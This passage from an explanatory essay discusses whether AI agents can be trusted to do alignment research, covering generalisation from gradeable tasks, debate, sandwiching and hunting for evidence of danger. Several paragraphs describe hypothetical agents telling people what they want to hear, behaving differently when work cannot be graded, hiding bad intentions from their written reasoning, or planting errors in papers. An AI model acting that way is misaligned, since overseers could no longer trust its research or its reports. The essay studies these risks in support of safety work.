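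Research on making AI more capable usually has safer tests than alignment research. To train an AI to trade shares, a company could start with imaginary money and later use a small amount of real money. If the AI lost that money, the company could try again. For alignment, the most direct test would be to deploy a superintelligence and see whether it causes a disaster. One worry in the note is that AI may therefore speed up capabilities research more than alignment research, so that safety work falls behind even if the alignment problem has a solution.

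How serious this problem is depends partly on how gradually AI improves. If each new system is only slightly more capable than the last, developers may see dangerous tendencies in systems too weak to do irreparable damage. A commenter on the note thinks this is likely, because progress has so far been fast but continuous. Bowkis and colleagues reply in effect that success with today's systems may not carry over to more capable ones, because current models often reveal bad intentions in their written reasoning and later models might not.

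Research done by humans has this problem too. A safety assessment written entirely by humans would be just as unsafe to test directly, and people have no better record to rely on when judging it. The case against delegating this research to AI also depends on the previous two premises, that AI's mistakes will be more alike and harder to notice.

### Generalising from easier tasks

One proposed answer is to train agents on research that people can grade and hope that they do equally good work on research that people can't. Clymer suggests how this might work:

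1. Developers give agents research questions on which the graders have no strong opinions, such as how student-loan policies will affect university enrolment. The graders score how well the agents respond to evidence and identify important uncertainties.
2. Developers keep recent research out of the training data and check whether the agents can make the same discoveries.
3. When developers face a real decision, such as whether to deploy a model, several agents with different training research the question and debate it.

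Clymer expects only better conclusions than people would reach by themselves, not perfect advice. The second step could provide good evidence that agents can do original research, but weaker evidence that they report honestly when nobody can check. Clymer accepts that an agent might know the truth and still tell people what they want to hear. The proposal assumes that agents start out without serious misalignment and stay that way. One commenter objects that agents may be able to tell original research from work that people know how to grade, and behave differently.

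Bowkis and colleagues raise a related problem. Developers might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that it will learn to design better ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent will learn to predict a faulty measurement. Developers also can't directly check whether its skill at predicting results carries over to designing tests, because they can't grade the designs.

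People can get indirect evidence about whether alignment research done by AI is sound. Carlsmith suggests training an AI on problems of difficulty level 1 and testing it on level 2, which people can still grade, before relying on it at level 3. This is useful if the step from 2 to 3 resembles the step from 1 to 2. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, warn that a strong model can become confidently wrong on examples in its weak teacher's blind spots, where human supervisors would most need its help.

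Leike argued in 2022 that developers should rely on generalisation as little as possible, since without evaluation they would be "flying blind". He preferred to let AI systems generalise only between similar tasks, with people continuing to check a random sample. That is safer, but it still depends on whether people can check the hardest tasks in the sample.

### Better oversight

The other proposed answer is to improve people's judgment with methods such as debate and recursive reward modelling, which split a hard question into smaller ones. Bowkis and colleagues think this helps only if the smaller questions are easier. For example, an assessment might depend on how well results from a small, deliberately misaligned model apply to a much larger one, and experts could disagree about that as much as about the original question.

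Combining the answers is also difficult. A safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another, unlike a logical argument, where the conclusion follows if every step is right. Bowkis and colleagues don't think existing methods combine such probabilities well.

One proposal is to have an AI condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people have time to examine. A second AI would try to predict the conclusions of the original research from the new studies alone, and more accurate predictions would indicate a better summary. This could save reviewers a lot of time and would leave them fewer results to combine. But if all the original research shares a false assumption, a faithful summary will probably share it too.

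Researchers can test such methods before anyone depends on them. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team use AI to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them. They also propose more sandwiching experiments, in which lay people use a method and experts judge the results. Good results would justify more confidence, though an AI's own errors may differ from planted ones.

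### Looking for danger instead of proving safety

Carlsmith points out that automated research can be valuable even if it never produces an AI researcher that people fully trust, because it can reveal evidence of danger. Such evidence is often easier to verify, like a reported bug in a program. If an agent reports that a model lies to users under certain conditions, people can recreate those conditions and check whether it does.

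Developers could use such results to fix the model or to justify a delay. If thousands of agents search and find nothing, that is weaker evidence, for the same reasons as when a critic finds no bugs in a program.
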